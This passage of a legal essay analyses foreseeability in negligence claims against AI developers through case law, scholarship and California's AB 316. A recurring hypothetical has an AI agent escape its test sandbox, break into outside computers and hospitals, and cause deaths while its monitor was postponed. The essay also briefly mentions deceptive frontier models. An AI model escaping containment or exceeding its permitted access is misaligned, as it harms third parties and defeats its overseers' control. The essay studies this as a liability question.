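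*Hughes* and *Doughty* offer more practical help because together they suggest how broad and how narrow a description of the harm can be. In *Doughty*, Lord Justice Diplock explained why the trial judge's description was too broad. The judge had reasoned that because some substances were known to explode in the vat, the factory had to keep out anything that could in fact explode, whether or not anyone knew it could. On that view, the explosion alone would make the factory liable, however careful it had been, and negligence would become strict liability. A description is too narrow if it includes details that would not have changed a careful person's precautions. In *Hughes*, the workmen should have left somebody on guard whether a broken lamp was likely to burn or to explode.

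The right description is therefore the one on which a reasonable person would have acted. This test is close to section 29 and rules out the most extreme descriptions that each side might propose, but people can still disagree about what a reasonable person would have had in mind.

### The test-escape case at three levels of detail

The families could describe the harm broadly, as an AI agent with strong hacking skills getting out of its test and harming other people. The engineer had predicted nearly that, so the harm was foreseeable. Diplock's objection has little force here, because the families rely on a warning the developer received in January rather than on the disaster itself. Their weak point is the word "harming", which covers both crashing a server and causing a death. The developer would say it could foresee only the crashed servers.

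The developer would describe every step from the unknown flaw to the 61 deaths, and nobody could have foreseen all of that. But most of it concerns manner, which is irrelevant under *Hughes*, and the numbers concern extent. Neither the flaw nor what the agent was looking for affected the case for the monitor. Without those details, the developer can argue only that deaths from interrupted medical care are a different type of harm from damage to computers.

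The third description, which lies between these two, is that an escaped agent took over strangers' computers and people who depended on those computers for their safety died. The jury would probably have to decide the case on this version, and the result would depend on evidence about March. The families would show that the developer was measuring the agent's ability to break into systems, and that computer attacks had disrupted hospitals before, as the WannaCry worm did in England in 2017. The developer would show that the warning did not mention anyone's safety, and that the escaped agent had no reason to seek out hospitals. A jury could reasonably find for either side, but the families have the stronger case because a developer that knows its agent can break into strangers' computers has reason to ask what those computers do.

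### Weil and Herbosch on a broad reading

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law Center, argues for a broad reading of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Abungu reports that Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm.

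Weil's reasons are economic. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil explained that AI systems put third parties at risk and that the price of the product does not reflect this. Making developers pay for the harm gives them a reason to take proper precautions, while leaving the choice of precautions to the companies, which have most of the expertise. A narrow reading of foreseeability would weaken that incentive, because new technology tends to fail in new ways and a developer could argue each time that the failure was too novel to foresee. Weil also thinks the way a system failed can reveal what its makers should have known beforehand, but warns against reading too much into it, since they did not know it would fail in that way.

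Maarten Herbosch's *Liability of AI Agents* (2025), an economic analysis of the law, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Abungu, Herbosch thinks that a developer or user can still be liable as long as a reasonable one would have foreseen the category of harm, and that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. In the test-escape case, the engineer foresaw the general risk that an agent would get out and interfere with other people's systems. But if the category of harm is bodily injury, which nobody at the company had mentioned, the families would have to prove more under Herbosch's formula than under Weil's.

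Much of Weil's proposal is already law. After *Hughes* and *Kinsman*, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that the harm came about in a surprising way. The proposal goes further only if "general risk" is broad enough to cover a type of harm that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen. That extension is open to serious objections. The Privy Council thought it unfair to make a person who risked minor damage pay for a disaster of another kind. Owen (2009) argues that an action cannot meaningfully be wrong if the person could not possibly have contemplated that it might cause the harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh of the US Supreme Court has worried that a vague foreseeability standard gives people little guidance on how to behave, although Witt and Savige doubt such worries are well founded.

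Weil prefers strict liability for training and deploying the most advanced systems, on the ground that these activities are abnormally dangerous. If the aim is to make developers pay for harms they had no reason to expect, a court or legislature should adopt strict liability openly instead of stretching the meaning of "foreseeable". But Weil's broad reading is sound where the developer knew of a danger and only the way it materialised was new, as is mostly true in the test-escape case.

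### A loss a thousand times larger

If a competent developer would have foreseen one death at worst, but a thousand people died, the loss would be about $10 billion instead of $10 million, using American regulators' value of roughly $10 million per life. Weil understands $10 billion to be about the most that liability insurance covers today.

Taken literally, the rule on extent makes the difference irrelevant, but the leading cases involved much smaller differences. Lord Reid spoke of damage "a good deal greater" than expected, and Lord Pearce noted that the boy's burns were no worse than an ordinary fire in the manhole could have caused. The flood in *Kinsman* did much more damage than a drifting ship usually does, but it was still damage to property along one river.

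Claimants may not need the rule on extent when a catastrophe has many victims. The Privy Council insisted that every claim "rests on its own bottom". Each family in the example sues over one death, and one death is exactly what the developer should have foreseen. The loss is a thousand times larger than that only if the claims are added together. Each family must show that its relative belonged to a class of people whom the developer's conduct endangered. The rule matters more when a single plaintiff loses far more than expected, such as a company whose entire data centre is ruined.

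A larger scale can also create a new type of harm. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to another. When the computers fail at every hospital in a region at once, patients die who would have been safe in a smaller outage. The developer would argue that this is a new danger, like the eruption in *Doughty*. The families would probably win by arguing that it is the same harm on a larger scale, since in both situations people die for lack of hospital care. Their case would be weaker if the agent had shut down a chemical plant's controls and released a toxic gas, because mass poisoning is a different type of harm from a server crash.

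A judge worried about total liability is more likely to deny a duty on policy grounds, as New York's highest court did after the 1977 blackout, than to hold that a thousand deaths are a different type of harm from one death.

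## Whether an AI system's unpredictability makes its harms unforeseeable

The developer in the test-escape case could also make a simpler argument, which does not depend on how a court describes the harm and would apply to almost any accident involving AI:

1. A developer cannot predict what its model will do.
2. Nobody can foresee what they cannot predict.
3. Harm that the model causes is therefore unforeseeable, and the developer is not liable for it in negligence.

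The black-box defence is the argument that an AI system's harms are unforeseeable because the system is unpredictable. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. If the defence worked, a company would be better protected from lawsuits the less it understood its own system.

### What the scholars meant

The defence draws on the work of legal scholars, but they were mostly describing a gap in the law and did not want developers to use it to avoid liability.

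*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) is mainly about legal tests of intent. In one example, a designer tells a trading program to make a profit and gives it a Twitter account. The program learns to repost news around the time of its trades. Some of the news is false, and a share price crashes. A fraud claim would fail because the designer intended only to make money and cannot tell what part the reposts played. Even when people can roughly rank a program's inputs by importance (a "weak" black box), they cannot reconstruct its strategy.

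Bathaee thinks that opacity also undermines tests that rely on foresight. As Abungu summarises it, if the people who built a system cannot foresee its results, it is hard to expect a reasonable person to do so. But Bathaee proposes a sliding scale of liability, not immunity. When AI only assists a human decision, the existing tests should mostly continue to apply. When AI acts by itself, liability should depend on how transparent the system was, what limits people placed on it and how vigilantly they monitored it. Bathaee says that a designer who failed to prohibit a program from placing deceptive orders was probably negligent.

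Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) listed emergence among the essential qualities of robots, along with having a physical body and seeming like social actors. Emergence means that a robot can be useful or harmful in ways nobody expected.

Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) goes furthest, arguing that AI-based robots are unforeseeable by definition, because designers who could work out every choice in advance would not need AI. Rachum-Twaig accepts that some harms are still foreseeable. If a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons nobody can explain, the crash is still an ordinary, foreseeable one, a point for which Rachum-Twaig cites Calo. The serious problem comes later, when robots can cause almost any type of harm. Courts would then have to either call these harms unforeseeable, which leaves victims without a remedy, or call them all foreseeable,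 which makes the foreseeability requirement meaningless.

Rachum-Twaig defines AI as programs whose behaviour is inherently unexplainable or unforeseeable to people, so part of the article's conclusion is built into the definition. Rachum-Twaig also acknowledges that the definition may not fit the technology of the time. The article's proposal is that courts presume negligence unless the people responsible for a robot have monitored it, built in an emergency brake, and kept supporting and patching it. The test-escape developer would want to quote Rachum-Twaig in its defence, but it would probably lose under this proposal because it had postponed its monitor.

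### Predicting an act and foreseeing a risk

The weakest step in the defence is inferring that a harm is unforeseeable because nobody can predict it. Nobody can say which car a drunk driver will hit, or whether he will hit one at all, yet drunk driving is a textbook example of a foreseeable danger. The owner of a bad-tempered dog does not know whom it will bite or when, and the dog cannot explain its behaviour. Courts have long handled such cases by asking whether the owner knew that the dog was inclined to bite.

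Employers are in a similar position. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), which Ramakrishnan discusses, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The judges emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. Nobody had to show that the bank could have predicted the particular scheme.

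Bathaee compares the difficulty of understanding a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, to that of understanding the human brain. The comparison helps injured people more than it helps developers, since employers have always supervised workers whose brains they could not inspect. Bathaee would reply that people can be questioned in court and leave emails behind, whereas a program cannot explain itself. That difference matters for claims that depend on the reason for an act, such as fraud. But a negligence claim depends on what the developer should have known about the danger, and the developer's staff can testify about that and produce their emails.

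Opacity also differs from unpredictability. A developer may not know why a model misbehaves but still know how often it does, by running the same test thousands of times. A casino likewise knows the odds of a roulette wheel but cannot predict the next spin. In a similar spirit, Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that liability should depend on how responsibly each person behaved given what they knew about the system's tendencies.

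A harm that surprised one AI developer can be foreseeable to the next. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to talk from Twitter users, and soon had to shut it down because it was posting racist and misogynistic messages. Rachum-Twaig uses Tay to show how AI can surprise its makers. But the next company to let a chatbot learn from anonymous strangers could hardly call the same result unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted any particular message. Failures can also be foreseeable because of how people use a system. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault* reports that Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, and several colleagues identified four foreseeable points of failure in the creation and use of autonomous systems. One is developers' failure to tell buyers about the many ways the system may not recognise real objects.

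This reply has limits because a test measures only the situations it covers, and a model may behave differently in new ones. Dog owners can also draw on centuries of experience with dogs, while a developer may be working with a model that is a few weeks old. The more a new model differs from earlier ones, the less a developer can learn about it from how those models behaved.

The reply also has to avoid Rachum-Twaig's dilemma. If the class of foreseeable behaviour is "anything an AI might do", every harm is foreseeable and negligence becomes strict liability, which was Lord Justice Diplock's objection in *Doughty*. But a court can define the class more narrowly by looking at what the system could do, what it could reach and how it had behaved before. An agent that can break into computers and might reach the internet could shut down a hospital, whereas a chatbot that can only produce text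 for one user could not, though it may give that user terrible advice. The class is narrow enough if a careful developer could have worked out from it which precautions to take, as the developer could from the January warning in the test-escape case.

### Opacity as a design choice

Another reply is to accept that the model is unpredictable and ask who made it that way. In *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024), Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar start from formal abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. A coffee machine, for example, takes in water and beans and produces coffee, and its engineer does not have to consider where the water and beans come from. When engineers draw such boundaries, they also make implicit claims about who is responsible for what. The paper argues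 that courts should examine these choices instead of accepting them as facts about the technology.

Abungu applies this to the black-box defence. Developers could build more transparent systems, such as decision trees, sets of fixed rules or small neural networks. They choose very large, complicated networks because these are more accurate and can do more, but they give up the ability to explain the results. They also choose to make the system autonomous. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers decide what to reward and let the model learn how to earn it, so they cannot specify how it will handle every situation. Abungu bases the proposal to relax the foreseeability requirement on these choices.

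Abungu considers three objections. The most serious is that abstraction hides complexity but does not create it, so the unpredictability comes from the technology itself and from the limits of what anyone can know at the design stage. Abungu calls this persuasive but incomplete, because building such a network is itself an extreme form of abstraction, and different choices could make the result less opaque. The second objection is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Abungu answers that the companies are trying to fix a problem they created, and that they put performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way, but courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

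The answer on industry practice is sound, but the other two do not fully succeed. A decision tree cannot write software or hold a conversation, so a frontier AI developer's transparent alternative is to build a different and much weaker product, or none at all. A court would then be deciding whether anyone should build frontier models, and judges and juries are unlikely to call the whole activity negligent. The heavy spending on interpretability also helps the developer's case, because if the best-funded research teams still cannot explain their models, a reasonable developer could not have explained them either.

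Even if a developer chose to build an opaque system, that does not show it could have foreseen the harm. Abungu points out that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct made the plaintiff's case hard to prove, citing cases such as *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned, with no witnesses, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths. The dispute was about what had happened, and the danger of an unguarded pool was obvious. The case therefore supports helping plaintiffs who cannot reconstruct what a model did, but gives much less support to a claim that the developer should have foreseen a danger nobody knew about.

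The design-choices argument is strongest against the complaint that it is unjust to blame a developer for a machine nobody understands, because the developer chose to build and run that machine. Choices made after the decision to build a large model matter more for breach, because real alternatives exist. For example, the test-escape developer could have bought the monitor and still had the same model.

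### Running a system known to be unpredictable

A developer that argues it could not foresee a harm because its system is unpredictable admits that it knew it could not tell what the system would do. In some circumstances that admission is evidence of carelessness, because known unpredictability is a reason to take precautions, just as a tiger's unpredictability is a reason to keep its cage locked.

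Rachum-Twaig doubts that this reasoning works for AI because of how courts judge breach. The Hand formula requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If nobody can estimate the probability or size of the harm, or say what precautions would prevent it, then according to Rachum-Twaig the only question left is whether to pursue the activity at all.

But people often take precautions against dangers they cannot specify. A laboratory seals off a new virus before anyone knows exactly what it does to humans. A developer can likewise limit which computers an agent can reach, monitor it with another program, keep a reliable way to switch it off, and release it first to a few trusted users. Rachum-Twaig's own proposals for monitoring and emergency brakes work this way. These general precautions become more valuable the less a developer knows about how its system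 will behave, because the developer cannot rely on fixing specific faults in advance.

Unpredictability alone does not make a developer negligent. A program that writes unpredictable poems endangers nobody, and many useful inventions surprised their inventors. The plaintiff must still show some reason to expect that the surprises could be harmful, usually through evidence of a dangerous ability or a record of bad behaviour. Ramakrishnan, for example, regards fraud by AI agents as "readily foreseeable" because tests had already shown that frontier models can be highly deceptive. A jury may also weigh the benefits, and decide that a developer was right to release an imperfect medical chatbot because it would help many more people than it harmed, even though nobody could predict which patients it would mislead.

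The test-escape developer would do badly on this analysis because it had evidence of both a dangerous ability and bad behaviour. If it told the jury that nobody could have known what the agent would do, the families' lawyer would ask why it had left such an unpredictable agent unmonitored.

### California's statute

California has barred one version of the defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a way to ensure accountability and mentions chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm.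 Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* reports that some developers had already tried the defence and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The statute restricts defences only narrowly. A developer cannot argue that the agent made its own decision and so broke the chain of responsibility, as a human criminal's decision sometimes does. Defendants can still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that somebody else was at fault. A developer can therefore still argue that no reasonable developer would have recognised the risk. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence.

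These arguments can sound alike in court. "The agent did something nobody told it to do" shifts blame to the machine, while "the agent did something nobody could have expected" concerns foreseeability, and a defence lawyer can easily turn one into the other. The wording adds to the difficulty because an affirmative defence is normally something the defendant must prove, but in a negligence case the plaintiff must prove proximate cause, including foreseeability. A sensible reading is that the system's autonomy can never be an excuse by itself, and that the developer needs evidence about what it tested, what it knew and what others in the field knew.

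On that reading of AB 316, a California judge would not let the developer whose agent escaped its test blame the agent, but the developer could still argue that the type of harm was unforeseeable.

### Garcia and Raine

Courts have said little about the black-box defence, partly because developers have preferred other arguments. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app. The company mainly argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech, and it also denied owing the boy a duty of care.

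In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the negligence claim. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty. She held that the mother had alleged enough to meet this test, because the companies had created a foreseeable risk, which they were in a position to control, by releasing the app to the public. She did not require the mother to allege that anyone could have predicted the particular conversations.

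The ruling helps plaintiffs, but it does not settle much. The judge considered only the allegations, and a trial court's decision does not bind other judges. Florida's test for duty is also unusually broad, so a judge in a state that looks closely at the particular injury might have ruled differently. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered breach or proximate cause.

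In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. In their complaint, filed in California in August 2025, they also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to release the model ahead of a rival, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model carefully, including for mental health risks, and that Raine had broken its terms of use. It also called his use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, which is a claim about the user's conduct, but did not plead that it was unable to predict its own model.

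One reason for this is tactical. A company that tells jurors it tested a product thoroughly cannot easily add that nobody could have known what the product would do. The black-box defence would also alarm customers and regulators. It may be more attractive after an accident like the test escape, where the developer has fewer people to blame because no user did anything wrong.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

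Even if the black-box defence fails in theory, a plaintiff who cannot find out why a model misbehaved may still lose because they cannot show what the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts address this with a malfunction rule. A plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of breach to reach the jury, which could find the developer careless without expert testimony or any other evidence on that point.

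The rule extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets jurors infer carelessness from the accident alone. Some versions depend on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the object that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks that control is weak evidence of whether an AI developer was careless, and prefers the version in the *Restatement (Third)*, where the test is whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

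Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could also combine. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. A chatbot that urges a user to kill himself, or tells a delusional user that his family is plotting against him, meets both definitions. A chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis meets neither, so an injured patient would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

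Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious failure is strong evidence of negligence, because either the developer skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. There are also practical reasons to infer negligence from such a failure. Experts on frontier models are scarce, and many have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models, so plaintiffs may struggle to find an expert witness. A predictable rule would also encourage people with good claims to sue.

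One objection is that lawsuits would reveal less if plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness. Plaintiffs uncover internal documents to prove it, and the bad publicity can deter a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan answers that it is wrong to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. The early cases also suggest that plaintiffs will look for damaging documents anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the award.

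It is less clear that the inference is justified for the most novel failures. *Res ipsa* relies on experience of why a kind of accident happens. In the early years of aviation, American courts often refused to apply it to plane crashes, because a careful airline could still lose a plane for reasons nobody understood. A developer could say the same about misalignment, since even the most careful company does not know how to prevent it completely. Jurors have a sounder basis for inferring carelessness when a consumer chatbot encourages a suicide, a danger that developers know about and can test for, than when an agent finds a new way out of a sandbox. Ramakrishnan's rule allows for this to some extent, because the jury may draw the inference but does not have to, and the developer can offer its own evidence. A stronger version, which Ramakrishnan also mentions, would require the developer to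 prove that it had been careful. Developers would then have to pay for harms when uncertainty about the technology kept them from proving this, which would be much closer to strict liability.

In the test-escape case, breaking into the maintenance firm and the hospitals would have been a crime if a person had done it, so the agent malfunctioned under the first definition. The families would reach the jury on breach even without the security engineer's message. They would still have to prove duty and proximate cause, because the malfunction rule applies only to breach.

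## Harms that had never happened before

The developer in the test-escape case would also tell the court that no AI agent had ever killed anyone by getting out of a test. Defendants have made the same kind of argument after a frost, two mass shootings, two terrorist attacks and a tsunami. Courts now generally accept that a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never happened before, but they disagree about what other evidence can substitute for an earlier incident.

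### The frost of 1855

In February 1855, water escaped from a street main in Birmingham and forced its way through the ground into a man's house. The waterworks company had installed the main and its fire plug 25 years earlier, using the best design then known, and they had worked well ever since. But one of the most severe frosts on record had set in that January. Ice had collected around the plug and, according to the company's engineer, may have stopped it from rising to relieve the pressure. The trial judge let the jury decide whether the company should have cleared the ice, and they found for the householder.

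In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (1856), the Court of Exchequer overturned a verdict against the company. Baron Alderson, whose definition of negligence lawyers still quote, thought a reasonable person would plan for "the average circumstances of the temperature in ordinary years". The company had done so, and did not have to prepare for a frost that went deeper than usual anywhere "south of the polar regions". The householder's lawyer had argued that a scientific man could have foreseen the accident, and that the company's men had seen the ice. Baron Bramwell thought it would be "monstrous" to blame the company for not foreseeing an accident whose cause took months to discover.

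Under the decision, a first occurrence can still be foreseeable. Frost was a familiar danger and only its severity was new, and nobody had warned the company what ice around a plug could do. The rule on extent did not help the householder because he had not proved carelessness. Alderson's test relies on a record of ordinary years, which a new AI model does not have, so its developer has to rely on tests, expert warnings and reasoning about what the model can do.

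### Prior similar incidents

Most of the debate in American courts over whether a harm can be foreseeable without earlier similar incidents has come in cases where a criminal attacks someone on business premises and the victim sues the owner for poor security. Under the "prior similar incidents" test, the owner had no duty to anticipate a crime unless similar crimes had already happened there. California's lower courts applied this test until 1985, when the state's Supreme Court rejected it.

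*Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* concerned Mervyn Isaacs, an anesthesiologist whom a gunman shot in a hospital car park. People had threatened others with knives and a rifle at the emergency room across the street, but Isaacs could not show an earlier assault in the car park itself, and the trial judge ended the case partly for that reason. Chief Justice Rose Bird (1985) wrote for a unanimous court that if victims must show an earlier similar crime, "the first victim always loses". She added that this rule discouraged landowners from securing places they knew to be dangerous, and that it was arbitrary because nobody could say how similar, recent or nearby the earlier crime had to be.

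Bird replaced the rule with a test called the "totality of the circumstances". Earlier incidents are useful evidence, but a jury may also consider the location, the condition of the premises and the kind of business. A danger is foreseeable if it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" that a thoughtful person would take it into account, even if it is less likely than not. Bird also described foreseeability as elastic, because a danger may have to be highly foreseeable to justify an expensive precaution but less so to justify a simple one.

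The same court narrowed the decision eight years later. A man had raped Ann M., an employee of a photo shop, at work in a San Diego shopping centre. Tenants had complained about security, and a security firm had recommended foot patrols, but the owner had hired no guards. Justice Edward Panelli (1993), in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center*, observed that violent crime had become so common that it was hard to think of any public place where it seemed improbable. If that were enough to require guards, he reasoned, landlords would become insurers of public safety. Because guards are expensive and nobody knows how many would deter a criminal, he held that a duty to hire them requires a high degree of foreseeability, which claimants could "rarely, if ever" prove without earlier similar incidents on the premises. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, accused the majority of reviving the test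 that *Isaacs* had rejected.

*Ann M.* left some room for a first victim to recover. Panelli suggested that violence at a similar business next door might be enough, and left open whether some properties are so dangerous that they need guards even without a previous crime. But later case law has been unfavourable to claimants. In 1999 a man deliberately drove his car into the playground of a California child care centre and killed two children. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), the Supreme Court of California ruled for the centre and its landlord because there had been no similar criminal act there. The highest courts of Kansas and New Jersey adopted the broader test in the 1990s, so whether a first victim can recover still depends on the state.

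Under the strictest version, the test-escape developer would argue that the agents' misuse of the software server in January was not a similar incident because it harmed nobody. The families would have a good reply even under *Ann M.*, since that case concerned the cost of guards and the monitor was a single, well-defined precaution. They could also argue that these cases do not apply, because judges hesitate to hold a landowner liable for a stranger's crime, whereas the developer built the agent and ran the test itself.

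### McDonald's in 1984, Cinemark in 2012

In 1984 James Huberty shot and killed 21 people at a McDonald's in San Ysidro, California. Survivors and relatives argued that the restaurant was in a high-crime area and that the company had considered hiring security guards but decided not to. In *Lopez v. McDonald's Corp.* (1987), a California appeal court held that the massacre was unforeseeable as a matter of law. Thefts and ordinary assaults nearby gave no reason to expect a mass murder, which the judges thought "so unlikely to occur within the setting of modern life" that no prudent business would plan for it.

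In July 2012 James Holmes propped open the exit door of a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, fetched guns from his car and shot into the audience at a midnight premiere, killing 12 people. The victims sued Cinemark, the owner, under a Colorado statute that requires owners to take reasonable care against dangers they knew or should have known about. Foreseeability was therefore the central question, much as it is in a negligence claim. Cinemark relied on *Lopez* and on the fact that nobody had committed a mass shooting in a cinema before.

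In *Traynom et al v. Century Theatres, Inc* (also known as *Axelrod v. Cinemark*), Judge R. Brooke Jackson (2014) let the case continue. He agreed with *Lopez* but thought that "the setting of modern life" had changed, citing a newspaper's list of 31 mass shootings between the San Ysidro and Aurora attacks. These took place in schools, shops and military bases and on a train, and a cinema audience is at least as exposed. He added that a specific threat, or an internal memo acknowledging the risk, would presumably have made even a first attack foreseeable.

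The victims had weaker evidence. In 2009 Cinemark's consultants had recommended procedures for an "active shooter", but their assignment was about drug cartels near the Mexican border. Two months before the attack, the Department of Homeland Security had told cinema chains that terrorists might copy an attack on a theatre in Somalia, though it said it knew of no specific plan. About 80 of Cinemark's 300 or so cinemas had hired extra security for the premiere, but the Aurora manager had seen no need for it. Jackson thought this evidence was barely enough for a jury, and stressed that he was not ruling that Cinemark should have known.

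Other victims sued in a Colorado state court, and the case reached a jury in 2016. According to Courthouse News, Judge Phillip Douglass let the jury decide even though the victims' lawyer accepted that no such massacre had happened in a theatre before. ABA Journal's *First trial of movie theater owner over mass shooting at Batman premiere* reports that he excluded the Homeland Security notice as irrelevant because it contained no specific security advice and there was no evidence that any cinema owner had acted on it. The jury found for Cinemark, which then asked for $699,187.13 in costs. An article from Duquesne Law describes the verdict as a finding that the shooting was unforeseeable.

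The victims had shown enough on foreseeability to deserve a trial, but they lost the federal case the next month on proximate cause. Jackson (2016), in *Nowlan v. Cinemark Holdings, Inc*, held that the gunman's planned attack was the "predominant cause" of the deaths and that no reasonable jury could find the lack of a door alarm or guards to be a substantial factor, even if those measures might have helped. That reasoning would not help the test-escape developer much, since no human criminal's act came between its test and the deaths.

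The two shooting cases also show that disasters at other companies can change what is foreseeable. A frontier AI developer cannot ignore its rivals' accidents, just as a cinema chain could not ignore shootings in schools.

### The garage under the World Trade Center

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a public body, owned the World Trade Center and ran a car park beneath it. In 1984 its executive director, Peter Goldmark, consulted Scotland Yard and reported that the British police were "appalled" to hear that the public could park directly under the towers. In July 1985 an outside consultant, Charles Schnabolk, called an attempted bombing "probable" and the car park highly vulnerable.

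The Authority's own Office of Special Planning finished a report that November describing how a driver could take a vehicle containing a time bomb into the public car park, leave by elevator and let it explode in the basement. The office recommended ending public parking, or at least guarding the entrances and searching some vehicles. Management rejected the proposals on the car park a month later, citing inconvenience and lost revenue. In 1986 another firm of consultants imagined a small delivery truck, loaded with several hundred pounds of explosive, on one of the access ramps.

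On February 26, 1993, terrorists drove a rented van onto an access ramp, lit a ten-minute fuse and left. The bomb killed six people and injured hundreds. By then the reports had been forgotten, and neither the Authority's director nor the Center's director had heard of them.

In 2005 a jury found the Authority negligent and assigned it 68 percent of the fault and the bombers 32 percent. An appeal court upheld the verdict in *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.* (2008), in an opinion by Presiding Justice Jonathan Lippman. The Authority no longer argued that the bombing was unforeseeable as a matter of law. It argued that the claimants also had to prove that an attack was likely, and that they could not do so without earlier attacks on the premises. Lippman answered that the law requires "notice, not history". He reasoned that the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before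 an owner must act. When the harm could be immense and the burden of reducing it is small, a real possibility is enough to require precautions, and the owner cannot wait for a catastrophe before taking them.

The evidence on cost hurt the defense. Ending public parking would have removed only 400 of the 2,000 spaces. A former executive director testified that the lost revenue would have been "inconsequential", and the Center's net income was about $100 million. A security expert testified that the owners of other prominent buildings had removed or restricted public parking on his advice.

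New York's highest court reversed by four votes to three in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (2011). Judge Theodore Jones's majority opinion relied on governmental immunity, which protects public bodies from liability for discretionary decisions in their governmental work. The majority treated the Authority's security planning as police protection, while the dissenters thought it had acted as an ordinary commercial landlord. The court did not hold that the bombing was unforeseeable, but because it reversed, Lippman's opinion has persuasive force at most. Many of the 648 claimants had already settled, according to Business Insurance's *New York Port Authority not liable in 1993 World Trade Center bombing* (2011).

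Jones described the warnings very differently from Lippman. The planning office's 1985 report had also rated a car bombing in the garage "low risk". In 1991 consultants scored the garage's vulnerability at 7 out of 350 and the shopping concourse's at 350. The Center had recorded about 350 bomb threats and scares in a decade, two of which involved the garage. On this account, the Authority had reasonably sent its police where the danger seemed greater. The two judges also disagreed about whether the 1986 consultants had recommended ending public parking.

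A private AI developer could not normally claim governmental immunity, but it could present evidence like Jones's to a jury. Large organisations receive many warnings, and each looks more important after the disaster it described. Such evidence would be less help to the test-escape developer, because nobody there had rated the escape a low risk. Its head of research had agreed with the engineer but delayed the monitor for commercial reasons, much as the Port Authority's management had worried about parking revenue.

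### September 11

People injured on the ground in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and relatives of the dead sued the airlines and airport security companies for letting the hijackers aboard. The defendants argued that no terrorist had previously used a hijacked airliner to destroy buildings. Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered the argument in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a case under New York law and a special federal statute.

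Hellerstein first held that the airlines owed a duty to people on the ground. Planes had crashed into houses before, and the defendants' lawyer conceded that an airline owes a duty to the people below when poor maintenance causes a crash. The airlines were also best placed to control who boarded. Congress had capped their liability at their insurance coverage, which eased any worry about unlimited claims. A judge hearing thousands of claims against an AI developer would still have that worry unless a legislature set a similar cap.

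He then had to decide whether the attacks were among the dangers that passenger screening exists to prevent. The defendants described the hazard as a suicide attack on buildings, but Hellerstein described it as hijackers taking control of a plane, which might then crash and kill people below. He reasoned that this danger was foreseeable, and that the hijackers' purpose and choice of target only affected how the harm came about. He acknowledged the risk of judging "with the wisdom born of the event", but refused to dismiss the claims. FindLaw's *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* criticised him for not explaining his reasoning fully. He did not decide whether the airlines were careless or whether the terrorists' crime broke the chain of causation, and no jury ever did, because the families settled, the last in 2011.

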